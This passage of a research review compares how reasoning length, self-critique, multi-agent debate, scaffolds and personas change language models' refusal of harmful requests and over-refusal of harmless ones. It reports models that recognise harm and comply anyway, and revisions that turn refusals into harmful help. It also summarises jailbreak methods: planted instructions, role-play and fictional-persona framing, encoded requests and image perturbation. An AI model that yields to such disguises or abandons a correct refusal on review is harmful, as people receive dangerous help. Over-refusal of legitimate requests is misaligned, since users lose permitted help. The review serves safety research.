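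The picture reversed when Wu and colleagues graded the reasoning trace instead of the final answer. A trace failed if it contained the secret, the planted instruction's output or harmful content, even if the answer was safe. On harmful requests, longer reasoning lowered the models' safety by 20% to 40% on this measure. Much of this is arithmetic. If every token carries at least a small risk p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token in a trace of L tokens is at least

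1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token carries a risk of one in 10,000, the cumulative risk is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The reversal therefore doesn't show that a model becomes more willing to help as it reasons. It still matters when users can read the trace, because they can see any harmful instructions in it even if the model finally refuses. Hiding the trace only partly solves this if the model can call tools while it reasons. In a simulation of that situation, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

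### The RICH hypothesis

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why extra computation protects some models and not others. Its Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH, is that extra computation helps more when a model's training data resembles the components of the attacked input. A model can obey a safety rule on a manipulated input only if it can still follow instructions on inputs of that kind, and more reasoning won't restore that ability if the manipulation has destroyed it. Models that are robust to begin with should therefore gain the most.

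The researchers compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The versions had no, light or heavy training on images that an attacker had altered. An attacking program adjusted the pixels of a new image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. The researchers added computation crudely, by repeating a protective instruction in the prompt. When the attacker could make large alterations, five repetitions raised the average number of steps the attack needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the version without this training, from 6.7 to 9.2 for the lightly trained one and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the heavily trained one. The lightly trained version benefited more when the attacker could make only small alterations, with the average rising from 18.8 steps to 27.2, as the hypothesis predicts.

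Another experiment used an actual chain of thought on 200 altered images. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points in the untrained version, 9.5 in the lightly trained one and 11 in the heavily trained one. Only the last two gains were statistically significant, but 6.5 and 9.5 points are close enough that this experiment provides weaker support than the first. In a separate reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, thousands of tokens of reasoning brought significant gains only after the researchers hardened the part that processes images.

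If the hypothesis holds for refusal, longer reasoning would help against disguises similar to those in a model's safety training but do little against unfamiliar ones. That could explain why o1 improved while Qwen3 and Pangu gave unsafe answers more often with thinking on. But McDonald and colleagues measured wrong answers about pictures, so applying the hypothesis to refusal is an analogy.

### Reasoning effort in 2026 models

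Recent frontier models benefit less from longer reasoning than o1 did, at least when they act as agents. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning planted instructions for GPT-5.6-Terra. Its first attempt succeeded 19.4% of the time at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. The success rate fell as effort rose, as it did for o1, but it stayed far from zero. The attacker had trained against this same model, which made the test harder.

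In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) let GPT-6-Astra control a simulated robot arm in 36 tasks. These were malicious requests (such as drawing prohibited images), ordinary requests that the scene made dangerous, and tasks in which someone had planted an instruction. The share of tasks that ended unsafely rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 75% at medium and 94% at high. The model refused nothing at any level, so weaker refusals can't explain the increase. Higher effort made the model better at completing tasks. Its success rate on malicious requests rose from 50% to 100%, though there were only eight of them.

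The length of a trace also doesn't show what the model reasoned about. *RAPO* (2026) reports that reasoning models spent a larger share of their reasoning on safety when they refused an attack than when they complied, and that this share shrank as the attacks became more complex. A long trace may therefore consist mostly of work on the task. The correlation doesn't establish that thinking about safety causes refusal, since a model may write about safety because it is already going to refuse. Experiments that steer what the model reasons about provide a more direct test of causation.

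### Asking for the purpose first

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) describes an early method of this kind. The model first states the essential intention behind a request without answering it, then takes that statement into account when it responds. The method's weakness is that the instruction to analyse intent is just more text in the prompt. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) found that the method did poorly against complex disguises, which can override the instruction or get the model to adopt a role before it has analysed the request.

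*Don't Command, Cultivate* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a study of "System-2 alignment", a term based on the psychological distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The researchers first tested o1-preview. On 20 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, it avoided an unsafe answer 17 times, compared with 13 for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. On 20 harmless prompts written in the same style, o1-preview refused two and GPT-4o none. When the researchers encoded harmful requests as mathematics, o1-preview handled only 3 of 20 safely. Adding a reminder to consider whether the instruction was safe raised that to 16. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that o1-preview could recognise the harm and often didn't check for it without a reminder.

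They then tested three small open models on 210 disguised harmful prompts and 210 disguised harmless ones, with no cue, with a plain step-by-step cue, and with a step-by-step cue that also asked the models to consider safety. The table lists the results in that order. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates, counting every safe response to a harmful prompt as a refusal.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered unsafely | Harmless prompts refused | d′ |
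|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81.4% → 72.9% → 56.2% | 8.1% → 9.5% → 10.5% | 0.5 → 0.7 → 1.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 61.0% → 69.5% → 38.6% | 9.5% → 8.6% → 19.5% | 1.0 → 0.9 → 1.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 23.3% → 25.2% → 15.2% | 21.0% → 20.5% → 46.7% | 1.5 → 1.5 → 1.1 |

The plain cue had no consistent effect, much as in the other experiments with small chat models. The safety cue reduced unsafe answers in all three models. Mistral's improvement came mostly from getting better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Qwen's ability to do this hardly changed, so it mainly became more inclined to refuse. Llama, initially the safest model, became worse at telling them apart and began refusing almost half of the harmless prompts. If anything, this is the opposite of the pattern in the image experiments, where the most robust model gained the most.

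Training produced better results than prompting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuning each model on responses that analysed the request before answering with fine-tuning it on direct responses. The analysis raised d′ from 1.4 to 2.6 in Llama and from 1.4 to 2.5 in Mistral by reducing both unsafe answers and over-refusal. In Qwen, d′ was almost unchanged (1.7 and 1.8).

### Safety chain-of-thought

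*Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes safety chain-of-thought, a fixed routine in which the model analyses intent before responding. The model first summarises what the user wants, to strip away distracting context. It then checks the summary against eight categories of harm, such as self-harm and privacy violations. If it finds a match, it explains the match and refuses. Otherwise, it answers.

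To teach the routine, the researchers started with 4,994 short harmful requests and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in unusual styles and misleading contexts. They paired each one with an analysis and a refusal. They also added harmless requests with the same kind of analysis, followed by the model's own original answer. Without these harmless examples, the trained models refused everything and scored zero on mathematics.

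The researchers trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in this way and tested them on openly harmful requests and 26 types of attack. Role-play attacks on Mistral succeeded 72% of the time before training and 2% after it. Three prompts that asked the untrained model to reason about safety lowered the rate to between 8% and 17%. Most other attacks on the trained models succeeded less than 3% of the time. The main exception was an automated search for effective wording, which still succeeded 38% of the time on Mistral.

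Safety reasoning explains only part of the improvement. Yang and colleagues also trained versions on the same rewritten requests with the analysis removed. Role-play attacks succeeded against these versions 1% of the time, so training on varied harmful requests was enough to stop nearly all of them. The analysis made a bigger difference for requests translated into Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi. On average, these succeeded 31% of the time against the original Llama, 20% against the version trained without the analysis, and 3% against the full version. Summarizing the user's purpose may help with translated requests because it restates unfamiliar wording in familiar terms.

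The researchers checked for side effects with tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.7 points. These questions look nothing like harmful requests, so the small losses are poor evidence about over-refusal.

### Harmful goals that a model must infer

*SafeRBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning traces, reports that models that read intent more accurately also tend to give safer answers. This could suggest that a model that understands what a user is after will refuse when it should. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) put this to a harder test in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and hid each goal in a text in two ways. In one condition, a passage stated the request outright. In the others, the model had to combine several passages to infer it. The question at the end was neutral and identical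 in every condition. Some texts contained only the relevant passages, while others also included up to 64,000 tokens of unrelated material from books.

The table shows the share of safe responses from six of the 15 models. The figures for inferred goals are averages over three conditions that required different kinds of inference.

| Model | Stated, short text | Inferred, short text | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
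|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 100% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% | 91% | 98% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 36% | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 35% | 96% | 15% |
| Average of all 15 | 100% | 55% | 95% | 42% |

Every model handled the stated requests safely in short texts but did worse when it had to infer the goal. The judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and anything below 5 counted as safe, including partial help and failures to work out the goal. The models' refusal rates on inferred goals may therefore be lower than the safety scores suggest.

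Trouble inferring the goal can't explain the gap. Fu and colleagues built harmless versions with the same structure and gave them to GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. When the model had to infer the harmless goal, it succeeded 95% to 100% of the time at every length. With the most demanding inference and the longest text, it inferred every harmless goal but responded safely to only 40% of the harmful ones.

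Raising GPT-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased safe responses to inferred goals from 72% to 92% in short texts and from 12% to 63% in the longest ones. Refusal rates on SORRY-Bench, by contrast, were flat. A likely reason is that longer reasoning helps when the model has to infer a request's purpose, but not when the request states it outright. However, the effort results cover only harmful goals, so part of the gain could come from a lower threshold for treating requests as harmful.

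The researchers also sorted GPT-oss-20b's responses to inferred goals in texts of 16,000 tokens, using its reasoning traces.

| Effort | Safe | Failed to recognise the harm | Complied with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, most failures occurred because the model didn't recognise the harm, and longer reasoning reduced these failures the most. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning can expose harmful intent. But the share of unsafe responses in which the model noticed a problem and helped anyway, adding a warning, grew from about a fifth at low effort to over two fifths at high effort.

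Inferring a purpose and acting on it are therefore separate abilities. A model can infer the combined purpose of a set of passages without assessing whether it is harmful, and it can detect the harm without refusing. Measurements inside models are consistent with this. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that GPT-oss encodes harmfulness and refusal in nearly unrelated directions. In an experiment from *SafeDepth* (2026), a model's internal activations already indicated that a prompt was harmful, yet skipping one later layer turned its refusal into compliance.

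Safety training designed for reasoning models increased safe responses, but it also made the models refuse many more harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, with two safety-tuned variants, SafePATH and STAR-1. Both variants responded safely to every stated request, up from 72% for the original. On inferred goals, safe responses rose from 34% to 82% with SafePATH and to 55% with STAR-1. Over-refusal on XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePATH and to 36.4% with STAR-1. If safe responses to inferred goals are treated as refusals and compared with refusals on XSTest, d′ falls from 1.7 to 1.1 for SafePATH and 0.5 for STAR-1. These values are rough because XSTest's short questions are not a matched control for goals spread across a long text, but they give no sign that either variant had become better at telling harmful goals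 from harmless ones.

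## Tests of self-critique, debate and agent scaffolds

Self-critique can make an answer safer or less safe, because the draft being revised may be a refusal or may already contain harmful help. The direction seems to depend on what the model is asked to look for. In one early experiment, critiquing drafts for harm removed nearly all harmful answers. When researchers asked small models only to improve their answers, the models became more likely to comply. Results vary more for teams of agents and for scaffolds, and few of these studies measure harmful compliance directly.

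### Critique that looks for harm

Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024), in *Break the Breakout*, turned Self-Refine into a defence against disguised harmful requests. They tested three open models with 7 billion parameters. Llama-2-chat had extensive safety training, while Zephyr and Starling had little. A separate classifier scored each draft for harm, and the loop ended if it judged the draft safe. Otherwise, the model was told to describe what was harmful about the draft, then rewrite it to open with a refusal, explain the risks and offer a harmless alternative.

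The table shows the share of each model's 2,623 answers that the classifier judged harmful. The researchers stopped testing Llama-2-chat after one round because no harmful answers remained.

| Model | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 79.7% | 5.3% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Starling | 74.1% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
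| Llama-2-chat | 11.9% | 0% | – | – | – | – |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the rates levelled off after about four rounds. For comparison, a system prompt that reminded Zephyr to be responsible lowered its rate only to 64.4%.

In the loop, the model didn't have to discover that its draft was harmful, because the classifier had already decided that and the prompt included the verdict. The loop also couldn't make an acceptable draft worse, since it never rewrote a draft that the classifier had passed. The same classifier then graded the final answers, so any harmful answer it missed counted as a success for the loop. It was given at most 128 tokens of each answer, so it could miss harmful content that came after an opening refusal. These weaknesses make differences of a fraction of a percentage point unreliable, but they are unlikely to account for a fall from 80% to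 5%.

Keyword matching would have missed most of this fall in harmful answers. After the first round, the classifier judged only 5.3% of Zephyr's answers harmful, but 70.9% still contained no stock refusal phrase.

The levelling off has at least two possible explanations. One comes from research on moral self-correction, in which a model revises an answer on moral grounds without being told what is wrong with it. Guangliang Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that repeating the instruction to revise activates moral concepts inside the model and makes it less uncertain, and that further rounds change little once those concepts have stabilised.

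The other explanation is that only the hardest cases stay in the loop. Zephyr's first round fixed 93% of the harmful drafts, but the second fixed 45% of those that remained, the third 28% and the fourth about 10%. Kim and colleagues found that most failures occurred during rewriting. As in the experiments with inferred goals, recognising harm was not enough to make the model refuse. It would describe the harm correctly and then follow the original request again, because the attacker's instructions were still in the prompt. Marking the request and draft as data lowered Zephyr's first-round rate from 5.3% to 1.8%.

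The experiment included no harmless requests, so it doesn't show how often the loop would turn a good answer into a refusal. That rate would depend largely on the classifier, because the prompt is an instruction to refuse whatever the classifier flags.

### Critique that asks for a better answer

*Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested critique that doesn't mention harm. In the self-critique loop, which produced up to 16 answers, the prompt asked the model only to give feedback on its previous answer and update it. In the debate version, two, four or eight copies of a model answered separately, read one another's answers, gave feedback and updated their own. One of the copies then chose the final answer.

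The harmful requests came from two collections. The first consisted of 37 prompts, mostly from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers) by OpenAI and Anthropic. Another 100 prompts, 50 in English and 50 in Korean, came from MultiJail. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

With the small model Qwen2.5-3B, both procedures raised attack success on all the prompt sets, and the self-critique loop generally raised it more than debate did. Across the loop's rounds, changes from a safe answer to a harmful one were almost twice as common as the reverse. Random variation wouldn't produce this imbalance, because if each round were a fresh attempt with the same chance of refusal, the two kinds of change would be about equally common.

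In one case, the model first declined to write a social media profile for a white nationalist. On review, it noted that the user was seeking a specific response and wrote the profile. In a debate, two copies of the model refused to explain how to steal a car. One of them then called the previous response accurate and valuable, offered a "slight update" and gave instructions.

Revision also made some answers safer. Llama-3.1-8B wrote jokes about a man's disability and religion, then withdrew them when it revised its answer. Its stated reason, that it couldn't help with private relationships, had little to do with what was wrong with the jokes. A safer second answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the critique identified the harm.

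Yang, Yi and colleagues suggest that attack success rose because the prompts contained no safety instructions. Without them, a model may treat a refusal as an answer that needs improving, because it does not help with the user's stated request. This would explain the contrast with Kim and colleagues' results, but the two experiments differ in other ways. Kim and colleagues used disguised requests, started from models that complied most of the time and rewrote only the answers that a classifier had flagged. Neither experiment varied only the critique question.

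In a further test, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a system prompt that described it as an ethical instructor and told it to refuse if necessary. Attacks initially succeeded less often than when the prompt told the model to be as accommodating as possible, but their success rate still rose over repeated rounds of self-critique. A general instruction to be ethical may therefore be too weak if the critique step asks only for feedback and an update.

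### When debate helps

Debate made most sizes of Qwen2.5 less safe but lowered attack success in the 14-billion-parameter version, the largest in the safety tests. Most debates between copies of that model began with a safe majority, with all copies or all but one refusing. In one case, though, a single harmful answer prevailed over the refusals. With the 3-billion-parameter model, two debates ended in a harmful answer even though every copy had initially refused.

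Mixing models from different families worked better than using copies of one model. Debates among Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B usually ended up about as safe as the safest participant, and the combination of Qwen and Llama became safer still. In one debate, Llama listed tools for cutting down a stop sign, then withdrew the list after Qwen's refusal was shown to it. Yang, Yi and colleagues argue that different models make different mistakes, so one can give a safe answer when another doesn't. Copies of one model are more likely to share a mistake and reinforce it.

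These results come from few prompts. In the set of 37, each prompt accounts for 2.7 percentage points. The tests included no harmless requests, so they don't show whether the safer debates also led to more refusals of legitimate questions.

### Review within teams of agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied critique in a setting closer to how companies use agents. Using five of Anthropic's Claude models, they compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

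No software could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 were discharged at $500 each, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to miss, and the researchers used the share of sepsis cases caught as the safety score.

A single agent usually gave safety more weight than a team did. Each team had eight programmers and a project manager who divided the work. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team scored 59 points lower than the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so the gap didn't consistently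 widen with capability.

Mutual critique didn't reliably close these gaps. The researchers tested three arrangements, in which programmers reviewed one another, each programmer had a dedicated reviewer, or all work went to the manager. They then repeated all three with instructions to check the safety of the whole system, but these reviews were also unreliable. Finally, they told every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety and should fix any problem they saw, which didn't work reliably either.

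Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, worked better. On the sepsis task, this raised the safety score by an average of 26 points over the ordinary team, slightly more than the 24 points gained by using a single agent. Results with the lead alone were uneven for two of the five models. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager also wrote a document at the start that set out safety requirements for the whole system. Together, the lead and the document raised the score by 32 points.

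Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They used a model to label whether any agent in a transcript had tested the finished software, found harm to patients and tried to fix it. This model had information about how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task. The evidence was weaker on the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

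Both tasks measure a trade-off between legitimate goals, not refusal. A higher safety score usually came with a higher cost, so the lead and the document may have made teams more cautious without making their software better at identifying sepsis. In a third set of tasks, which came closer to harmful requests, teams of agents wrote consulting proposals for clients, some of whom wanted to evade sanctions or manipulate voters. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. The grades measured the ethics of the proposals, so they don't show how often the agents declined the work.

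### Scaffolds and safety scores

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether putting a model inside a scaffold changes its scores on safety benchmarks. The main experiment covered six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and produced 60,112 scored evaluations. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

- ReAct, the single loop of reasoning and tool use.
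- A multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises a draft for unsafe, biased or false content and the first may revise it once.
- Map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, has separate model calls answer them and combines the results.

The benchmarks mainly measure over-refusal, along with bias, truthfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions). They don't measure harmful compliance. Only 125 of the 2,617 test items were unsafe prompts, and for those the grader recorded whether the model refused, not how much harm an answer could do.

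Averaged over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe by the benchmarks' definitions. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this share by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for practical equivalence. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

The averages obscure changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus 4.6's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%.

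Much of the map-reduce loss seems to come from splitting up multiple-choice questions, because the answer options usually don't reach the calls that work on the parts. Restoring the options on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in four models, but none in Llama 4. A lower score under map-reduce is therefore partly a measurement problem and only weak evidence that a scaffold makes a model less careful.

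The multi-agent scaffold gives more direct evidence about critique. Some of the bias questions come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". The critic raised accuracy on these questions from 96.8% to 98.6%, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage did contain the answer. The critic apparently made models less likely to give answers that might look biased, even when those answers were correct.

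A follow-up experiment varied the critic's instructions while keeping the number of model calls fixed. On the bias questions, mild instructions changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, while instructions to look aggressively for bias lowered it in all six models, by 2 to 22 points. On the truthfulness questions, instructions to look aggressively for misconceptions raised accuracy in all six, by up to 19 points. The content of the critique therefore mattered more than the extra calls.

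### Refusal inside scaffolds

The critic had little effect on over-refusal in the same study. The rate was 30.9% for direct answers and 32.0% with the multi-agent scaffold, a difference that could be due to chance. Map-reduce lowered over-refusal by 13.7 points on average, but it also made some models less likely to refuse unsafe prompts. Llama 4 refused 94.4% of unsafe prompts when answering directly and 83.2% under map-reduce.

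The benchmark's overall score rose by 8.4 points under map-reduce. Since three quarters of its prompts are harmless, the average figures imply that refusals of unsafe prompts fell from about 91% to about 83%. By this rough estimate, d′ hardly changed (1.8 and 1.9), so the result looks like a threshold shift. This may be because a call that receives only part of a request is less likely to include something alarming, whether the whole request is harmful or only sounds harmful.

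These refusal results depend heavily on the grader. An earlier version of the study used keyword matching, which Gringras later compared with a model judge on five secondary findings. Keyword matching would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of them. For example, on a measure of how DeepSeek-V3.2 handled borderline requests, keyword matching showed a 14.2-point fall, while the model judge's grades showed a 3.6-point rise. The main results on bias, truthfulness and sycophancy were unaffected because they came from multiple-choice answers.

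### A safety check and a way to refuse

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, built MOSAIC, a scaffold to improve refusal. The agent plans its next step, can run an explicit safety check on the plan, and then either acts or refuses. The check covers factors such as potential harm and whether an action can be undone. The agent refuses by calling a tool that ends the task with a stated reason.

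The researchers added this structure to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without retraining them. They also trained three small open models to use it, rewarding the runs that a model judge preferred in pairwise comparisons. They tested the models on AgentHarm, which pairs harmful agent tasks with harmless ones that differ only in intent. The table gives refusal rates before and after the change, and the d′ values calculated from them.

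| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% → 92% | 0% → 19% | undefined → 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 0% → 91% | 0% → 24% | undefined → 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 1.8 → 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 2.2 → 2.0 |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 1.7 → 2.1 |

The refusal rates of the two OpenAI models rose from 0% to over 90%, the largest effect of any scaffold described here. The baseline exaggerates this effect because its agents had neither a safety check nor a refusal mechanism, and the change added both at once. Agents that never refused could also still fail at harmful tasks. GPT-5's harm score, which grades how far an agent got with these tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 before the change and 0.06 after it, so much of the increase in its refusals must have come from tasks on which it was already doing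 little harm. GPT-4o's score fell more, from 0.31 to 0.07.

The OpenAI results also do not show whether the models became better at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones, because d′ is undefined for an agent that refuses nothing. Giving these agents access to a check and a refusal tool made them refuse most harmful tasks, but also about a fifth to a quarter of the harmless ones.

The open models changed much less. Qwen2.5-7B got better at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones. Qwen3-4B-Thinking became more cautious but improved little on harmful tasks. Phi-4, which had refused 43% of harmless tasks, became more permissive in general, and the success rate of attacks that planted instructions in the user's prompt rose from 19% to 28%.

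Agarwal and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the safety check from that of the ability to refuse. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had the refusal tool and could reason freely but had no explicit check. It refused 59% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% for the full version, so reasoning directed at safety made a large difference for this model. But Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which already reasons at length, used the explicit check on only 0.1% of its turns and still refused 89% of harmful tasks. A separate check may matter most for models whose ordinary reasoning doesn't cover safety.

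## Tests of personas, expert roles and stated credentials

Researchers use the word "persona" for three changes to a prompt. A developer or user can give the model a role, such as safety monitor or experienced chemist. A user can claim a role, for example by writing "I'm a doctor". A prompt can also frame the request as fiction, so that the model writes what a character would say. These changes may affect refusal for different reasons, but studies often combine them.

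Giving a model a role can raise or lower its refusal rate, depending on the role. When users state their credentials, models have given fuller answers in medicine but refused more often in computer security. Most of the studies used only harmful requests or only harmless ones, so they seldom show whether a persona made a model better at telling the two apart.

### Expert roles and accuracy

Studies disagree on whether giving a model an expert role improves its work. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, cite several that found benefits and several that didn't, including a test of 162 roles with no reliable gain. Their own experiments used six open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 12 personas. Eight personas were experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and writing. The other four were a critic, a safety monitor,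 a helpful assistant and a compliant one.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended tasks, which a model judge graded from 1 to 10, expert roles raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and 0.60 for science questions, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. In one case, Mistral-7B without a persona correctly gave the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but in the role of a mathematics expert it counted nine outcomes that total less than 3 instead of one.

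Hu and colleagues argue that personas strengthen what a model learned from being trained to follow instructions, such as tone and format, but interfere with recalling knowledge it learned earlier. They also note that the science role added no facts but steered the answers towards a structure that the judge preferred. The gains on open-ended tasks may therefore partly reflect that preference.

### A safety role compared with other roles

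Of the roles that Hu and colleagues tested, the safety monitor had the clearest effect on refusal. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, a long description of this role raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%, and a very short one raised it by 8.9 percentage points. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B received a request to play a character without restrictions. It complied and began to make threats, but it refused when given the safety monitor role.

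The next table compares a role matched to the task with the average of all 12 personas. The matched role is an expert in the subject for MMLU and the safety monitor for harmful prompts. The refusal rates are averages over three sets of harmful prompts.

| Model | Measure | No persona | Matched role | Average of 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU accuracy | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
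| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal | 60.3% | 67.3% | 59.4% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU accuracy | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal | 85.5% | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU accuracy | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | 52.9% | 62.0% | 53.1% |

The safety monitor persona raised refusal in all three models, but the average change across all 12 personas was less than a point, so having a role made little difference in itself. Individual roles may still have had opposite effects that cancel in the average, since the 12 include both the safety monitor and the compliant assistant.

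Average accuracy fell by between 1 and 19 points in these models, while average refusal stayed almost the same. Because the personas didn't improve accuracy, the experiment can't show whether an expert role that does improve a model's work also makes it more willing to help with harm.

With the expert role, Llama's accuracy on social-science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The role probably disrupted how the model gave its answers, so the drop may not reflect a loss of knowledge.

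Hu and colleagues report no over-refusal rate, so the safety monitor persona may have shifted the threshold for refusal, making models refuse more harmless requests too. They also tested two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs), which refused almost nothing with or without a persona. They attribute this to the lack of safety examples in the distillation data. But R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which appears to be one of these two models, responded safely to 72% of openly harmful requests in tests by Fu and colleagues, so Hu and colleagues' scoring may have missed some refusals.

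The researchers then tried to keep the benefits of personas without the loss of accuracy. Their method, PRISM, trains a model to imitate the answers it gave under a persona when the model judged those answers better, and leaves it unchanged for other requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM preserved MMLU accuracy and raised the refusal rate to 63.7%, an increase about half as large as the one from the explicit role. In Llama-3.1-8B, it left the refusal rate unchanged.

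### Hateful characters in a fictional frame

In *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three commercial models refused far less often when given persona prompts than when given direct requests. To create training data for hate-speech detectors, the researchers had eight models write statements about 34 identity groups in the voices of 2,285 characters. They had inferred 1,285 of these characters from hateful forum posts and took the rest from a general collection.

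| Model | Refusals, direct request | Refusals, persona in a fictional frame |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.2% | 29.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100% | 79.9% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 87.7% |

The persona prompts also presented the task as fiction, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the role from that of the fictional frame.

The direct and persona prompts may also have asked for different things. Half of the prompts in the full dataset asked for positive views of a group, while Zhang and colleagues describe direct prompting elsewhere as asking for negative content. They report 3,400 prompts per condition, but the persona refusal rates match those for the full dataset of 155,380 prompts per model to the first decimal place. This suggests that the persona figures include the positive requests. If so, those harmless requests could account for the entire drop in refusal rates for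 Gemini and Claude. GPT-4o-mini would still have refused at most 59% of the negative requests, at least 37 percentage points fewer than when asked directly.

The researchers identified refusals by keyword matching. They then used a second filter to find disclaimers and replies that discussed hate speech without adopting the character's voice, and counted these as refusals too. These made up another 8.6% of outputs across the eight models.

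Few of the non-refusals were hateful. Zhang and colleagues had four language models and two moderation tools judge each text, and counted it as hateful if at least four of the six classified it that way. The hateful share of non-refusals was 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini, 3.9% for Gemini and 4.3% for Claude. Even if all of GPT-4o-mini's hateful texts came from negative requests, only about 5% of those requests would have produced one. The 67-point fall in refusals is therefore much larger than any increase in harmful compliance.

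The results for the safety monitor and the hateful characters are compatible if a persona's effect on refusal depends on the content of the role. A model playing a safety monitor stays in character when it refuses, but one playing a bigot breaks character if it politely declines to give an opinion. Similarly, the effect of a critic in the self-critique experiments depended on the instructions it was given.

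*PersonaHate* gives some further evidence for this explanation. GPT-4o-mini wrote hateful text 21.3% of the time when given characters inferred from hateful posts, compared with 6.8% for characters from the general collection. But both rates exceed the 3.6% reported for the same model overall, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or measure something different. The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

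### Demographic roles on harmless tasks

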